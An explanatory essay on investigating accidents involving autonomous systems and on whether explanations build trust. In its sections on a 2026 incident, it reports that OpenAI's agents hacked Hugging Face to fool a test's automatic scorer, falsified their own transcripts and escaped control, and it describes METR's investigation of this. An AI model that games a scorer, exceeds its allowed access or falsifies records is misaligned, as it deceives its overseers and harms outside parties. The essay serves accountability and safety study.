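In the imaginary case of Rose, whose robot failed to call for help after she fell, the diagram has two end points, the fall, which the robot did not cause, and the missing alarm. The robot had several ways to raise the alarm, and all of them failed for different reasons, but its lost connection to the home's central hub would have been enough by itself to prevent the alarm. The first recommendation is therefore a backup connection over the mobile phone network.

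The but-for test has the same weakness in an investigation as in court. Disinfectant had probably damaged the robot's sensors, but the connection was down, so even working sensors would not have produced an alarm. Under a strict but-for test, the disinfectant would not count as a cause. The investigators still advise the cleaner to stop using it, because they are looking for anything that could cause the next accident.

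The proposed team has five members: an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on human-robot interaction, an independent expert on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have a stake in the findings. The team needs their knowledge, since the manufacturer may be the only one able to interpret its logs, but they could share it without having a say in the conclusions.

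### A staged accident with real investigators

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this kind of inquiry. An exoskeleton is a wearable powered frame, in this case one that helps with lifting. In February 2024, volunteers in a Bristol laboratory played two warehouse workers ("Paul" and "Mike"), a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and an expert from the manufacturer. Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole plot beforehand. Two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot it involved.

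In the story, Paul and Mike scuffle, and Mike falls. Mike goes home, and Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a new supervisor. A box falls on his face and knocks him out. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

The investigators interviewed everyone and then read the exoskeleton's ethical black box, which had stored 12 values every second.

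| Question | Witnesses | Recorder | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes and Paul said no | No arm movement by the exoskeleton, but no data from its muscle sensors | Low |
| Why did the box fall on Paul? | Paul blamed the exoskeleton and the manager blamed Paul | All values fell to zero, which showed a loss of power | High |

The investigators needed both the recorder and the witnesses. Without the recorder, they would have had to choose between Paul's account and that of his manager, who blamed the person nearest the machine. But the recorder could not show that Paul had ignored advice to take a break or that he was working unsupervised. Witnesses supplied those facts, which led the investigators to recommend that instructions to take a break be mandatory. They also recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, a fail-safe to keep the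 exoskeleton from freezing under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

The missing muscle data came from a real, unplanned fault. It also exposed a flaw in the recorder, because a row of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues now recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot is on and working. The investigators found the raw data hard to interpret and wanted a way to play them back. In hindsight, they would have read the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, though they warned that a log can be persuasive but incomplete.

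This was one small trial. Its organisers had cut the power themselves, so the investigators were looking for a cause that showed clearly in the data. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had also helped to write the framework. The trial supports combining records with testimony, but it could not test what happens when a manufacturer has something to hide.

### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a much harder case. At the end of July, OpenAI agreed to let in outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

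OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how good OpenAI's safeguards were and whether its planned repairs would work. It also left out a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

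OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set for the third visit, which led them to revise the report significantly.

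They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. This conclusion rests largely on the agents' chains of thought, which can be unfaithful. Here they were damaging, though, because agents acknowledged in them that the attack was outside their task. Nobody could test the conclusion by rerunning the agents with one fact changed, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents.

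The agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of the technique. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases they knew about. They also could not rule out subtler falsification.

They also disclosed other limits. They estimated that they had records of a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Many transcripts were far too long for anyone to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident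 that they would have noticed if it had.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics called the team too small and its remit too narrow, and asked why no outsider had examined the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to the reliance on a model that had taken part in the attack. Their main complaint was that no other industry would call the investigation independent, because OpenAI chose the period, controlled the evidence and could edit the result, and the investigators needed its goodwill to be invited back.

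METR's investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The effect on drafting is more troubling than the redactions, because readers can see where the report marks a removal but can't tell where an author softened a sentence.

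Still, OpenAI widened the access twice, and without the visits the public would have had only the company's account. The report is good evidence on the questions it covers, but it cannot show whether OpenAI was careless, because the agreement excluded the safeguards. In an NTSB investigation, the manufacturer takes part and supplies experts, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the report.

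### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had legal powers that METR lacked. According to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in late September. He sued on 16 November, and his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

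The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control when it did not. The suit also alleges public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants a court order to stop the practices, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total owed would therefore depend heavily on how a court counts violations.

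The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with protections removed, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little supervision. It also says OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

Much of this matches what OpenAI and METR had already published, including the coordinated action by hundreds of agents and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Two published facts bear on whether the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and it said in a conference talk that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. These were warning signs, but they do not show that anyone at OpenAI noticed them before the attack. The state's most quoted figure, that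 OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from what the company told the Attorney General's Office.

OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and Smalley quotes its statement that it had "commissioned and published a separate independent report". Its spokesman also said the suit singles OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That argument may help show that OpenAI was no worse than its competitors, but it also makes the attack look more foreseeable. A whole industry can also fall short of reasonable care, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

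### Does candour expose a company to liability?

When a company publishes a detailed report on harm caused by its autonomous system, claimants in American courts can generally use its statements against it and use the report to identify which documents to demand. Claimants usually cannot use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, but no similar rule covers a published account of what went wrong. A company that expects claimants to quote its report in a complaint may publish less next time, or hire investigators through its lawyers in the hope of keeping their findings confidential.

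A company can also face legal consequences for withholding information. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety agency. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and in 2024 the company admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In its complaint against OpenAI, California likewise cites the company's alleged refusal to share information as part of the problem.

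The OpenAI case is weak evidence that candour was a mistake, because Hugging Face had detected the attack itself and OpenAI could not have kept it secret. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes 15 states pressing the company for more information. A company is more tempted to stay silent when an agent does something dangerous inside its own systems and no outsider notices.

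### Duties to report

Some laws now take part of that choice away from companies. The rows below on European and Californian rules follow the summary in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The last row covers a standing order that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021 and revised in 2025.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline |
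|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Death or injury after a leading AI model escapes control or someone steals it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model that materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
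| US order on automated driving | Crashes with an automated system in use at or just before impact | 5 days for the most serious |

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York has adopted the same definition in a law due to take effect in 2027. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the postponed European rules for those systems begin in December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate European duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

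The American order would clearly cover a crash like the cyclist's, but these rules fit the Hugging Face attack badly. The attack injured nobody, so in California the relevant clause would be the one on deception. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents falsified records during a test of hacking, which was not designed to provoke deception. But they seem to have been trying to fool an automatic scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as deceiving the developer and whether it materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

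A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

People also disagree about whether companies should report near misses. Article 73 does not cover them, and California's definition includes only a few. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because small failures can reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. Others worry about the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports. Aviation avoids much of this conflict with a voluntary system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and mechanics report mistakes in confidence, and the aviation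 regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded.

Similar protection would suit AI companies' near misses, because nobody has been hurt and so no victim loses a claim. Employees need a different kind of protection. California's law forbids leading AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which helps if a company keeps an incident quiet.

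### A standing body with the power to demand evidence

A permanent investigation body could combine the cooperation METR could rely on with California's power to make demands. METR had no such power, and California says it got little cooperation. The Decoder reports that METR proposes investigations in which independent researchers have deep access and look for root causes. The researchers would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. The OpenAI agreement excluded both questions. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

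The proposal would be stronger with legal force behind it. An investigator who must be invited cannot insist on seeing the safeguards, and the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite one. Britain has already legislated for such a body for self-driving vehicles, but software agents have no equivalent. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who can investigate incidents and demand evidence to reduce risk without assigning blame.

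Companies can reasonably object that compulsory access would expose their most valuable secrets to more people. A public body could see everything and still leave technical details out of its report, as long as it, not the company, decided what to omit. Finding independent experts is a harder problem, because few people can analyse such incidents and many of them work for AI companies or depend on good relations with them.

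Such a body should not make it harder for injured people to sue. If a law protected everything investigators received, a company could hand over its logs and then refuse to give them to anyone else. Legislatures can avoid this by protecting only what the investigation creates, such as interviews and opinions about the cause, and leaving the original records open to disclosure in court. An engineer at the bus's developer could then tell the inspectors why the team had added the one-second wait without weakening the company's defence, and the cyclist could still obtain the log.

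The body would also need a threshold for opening an investigation. England's health service alone records more than two million safety incidents a year, and Winfield and colleagues note that hospitals and airlines investigate most of their incidents internally, leaving only major accidents to national bodies. AI developers could also investigate most of their own incidents if they had to keep the records and let the national body take over a case. Cost is another reason to reserve outside investigators for the most serious incidents. METR's investigation used $400,000 of computing to study roughly one week of activity.

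## Do explanations make people trust autonomous systems?

After investigators publish the cause of the bus crash, passengers still have to decide whether to board the next bus. The IEEE drafters assumed in 2016 that explaining a machine's behaviour would prevent public confusion and fear.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something they cannot fully predict or control. A machine is trustworthy if it does its job reliably. People can trust a dangerous autonomous bus or fear a safe one, so an increase in trust is good only if the bus is trustworthy.

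A user's reliance also differs from the public's confidence. Users rely on a system when they board the bus or accept a program's advice. The public includes cyclists who share the road with the bus and voters who may want to ban it. Most experiments test users for an hour or less, but the drafters were concerned with the public.

### Do explanations help at all?

*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding et al., 2025) surveyed 30 people familiar with self-driving cars, and 27 said they would trust a car more if it explained its actions. The team then built a display and a voice assistant to give such explanations and tested them on 20 university students in a simulator. The students first rode without explanations and, at least a day later, with them. The share who rated their trust at three out of five or lower fell from 47% to 14%.

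That looks like a large effect, but some of it could come from participants getting used to the simulator, since everyone had the explanations on the second ride. The team also reports 19 valid participants, but the percentages for the second ride fit only 14. If the other five had all given low ratings, the share would have fallen only to 37%.

A better test compares people who receive explanations with people who receive none. Winikoff (2026) ran such a test in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, using programs with explicit beliefs and goals. He also compared full explanations, which list everything that led to an action, with contrastive ones, which cover only why the program did one thing instead of another. Suppose an office robot picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee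 machine was out. The contrastive explanation, which answers "why your own card instead of a colleague's?", has two parts: the robot's own card was available, and the robot ranks that card above a colleague's.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people in three groups. Everyone read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each.

| Median trust, out of 5 | No explanation | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
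|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 | 3.67 |

(One passage of the paper swaps the two figures for full explanations, but the ranking stays the same.)

People trusted the machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind increased trust significantly compared with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read none. Those two results would be inconclusive after a strict correction for testing six situations. The study is therefore stronger evidence that explanations did not help than that they did harm, though with about 35 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit.

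Winikoff also showed participants both kinds of explanation and asked which they preferred. They preferred the full explanation in two situations, the same two in which it was associated with lower confidence in the machine. A company that chose explanations based on customers' preferences could therefore end up using the less reassuring kind.

The link between explanation and trust is positive but weak across many studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. They call this correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use. The results also differed between studies by much more than chance would produce, so the average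 may not apply to any particular system. The correlation also does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a program may find it easier to understand.

### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car drives well but explains its driving badly. They showed 232 people videos of simulated rides, with explanations on the dashboard and through a speaker. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions with identical driving. The analysis covers only scenes in which the driving was faultless.

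| Version | Example | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Would let it drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

Confidence fell further when the announced action would have caused an accident if the car had really taken it.

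A passenger who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has some reason to doubt what the car detects and to rate the car lower, even if its driving has not changed. Her doubt is justified if the announcement comes from the same perception system that controls the brakes. If a separate program guesses at reasons afterwards, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving. If a screen on the driverless bus had read "litter ahead" while a cyclist stood in the lane, passengers would have been right to lose confidence.

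The experiment probably made the errors more noticeable than they would be on a real ride, because people saw the same scene with different explanations. The participants were also young, with an average age of 24. Every version included an explanation, so the results cannot show whether an accurate explanation is better than none.

### Trust in wrong answers

Passengers could catch these mistakes because they could see the road, but people who cannot check an explanation often accept it. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a program's explanations and believed the program.

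Explanations can also make people accept a wrong answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

A useful explanation should widen the gap between two rates:

*P(accept | the answer is right) − P(accept | the answer is wrong)*

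Suppose a program gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its user accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, or 64 and 10. If explanations raise both rates by 10 percentage points, she accepts 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones. A trust survey would record an improvement, but the gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether she gains overall depends on how much damage the two extra wrong answers do.

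Explanations work better when they make an AI's answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. People followed wrong advice less often when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify.

A study that worries Atf and Lewis is weaker evidence for the danger of explanations than it looks. It tested a program whose task was to identify false claims about COVID-19, and explanations raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. But people who trusted the program's verdict on a false claim may have been trusting a correct answer.

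### Explanations and blame

The IEEE drafters also wanted explanations to help determine who is culpable. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with 1,153 people on how blame shifts when an AI explains a harmful decision. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a software developer whose job application an AI had rejected. One group got no explanation, another read that the AI had rejected her because she lacked experience, and a third read that it had rejected her because she was a woman.

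The explanation about experience did not significantly change how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company using it. The discriminatory explanation raised blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. In a second study, about a hospital's AI that gave low priority to a woman with heart attack symptoms, people also blamed the developer most when the explanation was discriminatory.

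*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that a program that gives reasons may look like a responsible agent and draw blame away from the people behind it. This did not happen in the hiring study. An explanation led people to blame the developer and the company more, but only when it revealed something wrong. A company that can choose among several true explanations therefore has a reason to pick one that reveals nothing wrong.

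People blame machines with or without explanations. In an experiment described in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user gave an AI a harmless goal, and the AI chose harmful means that caused financial losses. Participants blamed the AI more than the user.

An AI cannot pay damages, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the fault they had given to an AI. They had 199 American mock jurors each read two of four cases, such as one in which an AI leaked a manuscript, and divide the fault among the victim, the AI, its user and the company that deployed it. They then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In the first round, 36% of the jurors whose answers passed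 a comprehension check blamed the AI in at least one case.

Three jurors began with the same division in the manuscript case but ended with different ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who kept the others in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
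| Juror who shifted blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the loss is $100,000 and the court deducts the victim's share, the victim could recover $90,000 under the first juror's final division but only $75,000 under the last juror's.

When jurors divided the fault again without the AI, the victim or the user took on part of the AI's share in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it. Often the jurors had kept the other parties roughly in proportion, but in 26 cases the shift went beyond that. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may have changed their minds for other reasons. The result is still a warning for laws like California's, which stops companies from using an AI's autonomy as a defence, because jurors who cannot blame the AI may not blame the company instead. An explanation that traced the AI's mistake to a design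 choice might help the victim, but the researchers did not test this.

### When a doctor disagrees with the machine

An AI's output can also be evidence against a person who ignored it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, such as bleeding in a patient's brain.

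| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its "all clear" is wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The jurors' verdicts changed when they learned how reliable the AI was in general, even though nobody explained why it reached its result on this scan. An error rate helps jurors judge how much weight the AI's result deserved. If an attendant on the driverless bus ignored an alert, a jury should likewise learn how often the software raises false alarms.

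How the radiologist reads the scan also affects whether jurors find fault. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 mock jurors in which, in every scenario, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist missed the bleeding. Nearly 75% of the jurors found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that doctors have a growing incentive not to disagree with AI, which could lead to more unnecessary follow-up tests for patients.

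A doctor is most exposed to blame when she departs from both an AI's advice and normal practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed judgments by 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors, about a cancer patient harmed by treatment. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans rated a doctor who followed it at 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness and one who rejected it at 4.74. The German groups also favoured the doctor who followed it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting it made no significant difference.

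All these participants read short descriptions on their own. Real jurors hear lawyers and experts and argue with one another, which could strengthen or weaken the effects.

### What the public thinks

The wider public remains wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026) found the British the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that their greatest fear is job losses, which an explanation of why a car braked does not address.

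YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with self-driving cars, but that they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Robotaxis already operate in Los Angeles County, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used one, and that most doubted their safety.

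Use can also grow while public opinion worsens. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, worsened during 2026 while more of them considered using it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025) found a similar gap for AI in general. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

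### Cruise and Waymo

The histories of two robotaxi companies suggest how candour and a good safety record can help a company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her because it tried to pull over with her underneath. Cruise left the dragging out of its federal report. It also played officials a video that showed the dragging, but did not point it out, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings.

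California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Waymo has published detailed crash data for years. In November 2026, Fortune reported on Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still banned the cars from freeways on 11 November. Three cars had entered a construction closure on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026)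 reports that the state acted because cars kept entering construction zones despite Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction zone incidents and that there were no collisions.

The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covered only California. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that it was the second such halt of the year.

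California stopped Cruise's driverless cars altogether but let Waymo's keep running on city streets. Cruise's lack of candour probably made its punishment harsher, but the harm also differed between the cases, as Cruise's car had badly injured someone. A regulator made both decisions, so they are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks.

The freeway ban also shows that a good average safety record does not rule out problems in particular conditions. Most of the miles behind Waymo's crash figures provide little evidence about freeway construction zones, and if cars repeat a mistake after a repair, that is evidence that the repair did not work. To reassure the regulator, Waymo needs to explain why its cars entered the closures and show that they no longer do. The explanation is valuable because it helps the regulator check the repair.

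No experiment has compared the effects of candour, track record and explanation on public confidence. Cruise's history suggests that a company has a lot to lose by withholding facts. The experiments give little reason to expect that explaining individual decisions will increase confidence much. The source of an explanation may matter more than its content. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents tried an app that estimated their carbon footprints. The details of the calculation made little difference to their trust, which came mainly from knowing that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built the app.

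### Should explanations aim to raise trust?

Some people think companies owe explanations regardless of their effect on trust. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations of how institutions treat them in order to protect their own interests. A rejected borrower who knows the reason can correct a mistake or apply elsewhere. Similarly, under European data protection law, the Austrian phone customer had a right to an explanation of her credit score whether or not it would make her trust the scoring company. On this view, Winikoff's results are a reason to write better explanations but not to stop giving them.

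This argument is strongest for people harmed by a decision, such as the cyclist. It is weaker for a passenger on an uneventful ride, who has nothing to contest. It also requires faithful explanations, since false ones would not help the cyclist protect her interests.

Others object to the goal of raising trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting only the trustworthy. Atf and Lewis advise developers to work on making systems trustworthy, even if users don't trust them right away. They quote Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who write that a model people can understand may also "engender distrust", because it lets them decide for themselves. By this standard, an explanation succeeds if it shows passengers that a bus mistakes cyclists for litter and they avoid the bus as a result.

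Passengers can't measure reliability themselves. A new system has no long safety record, and even a good record may not apply after the next software update. People need other evidence, such as independent tests or accident reports, and explanations can be part of it if somebody outside the company has checked them. Too little trust can also lead to deaths. If driverless buses injured fewer people than human drivers, passengers who read about the litter label and went back to driving would make the roads more dangerous.

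Under Vredenburgh's argument, the developer would still have to tell the cyclist about the label. Someone who wants trust to follow reliability would also want the developer to publish the injury rate, so that passengers could judge how much to worry about the mistake.
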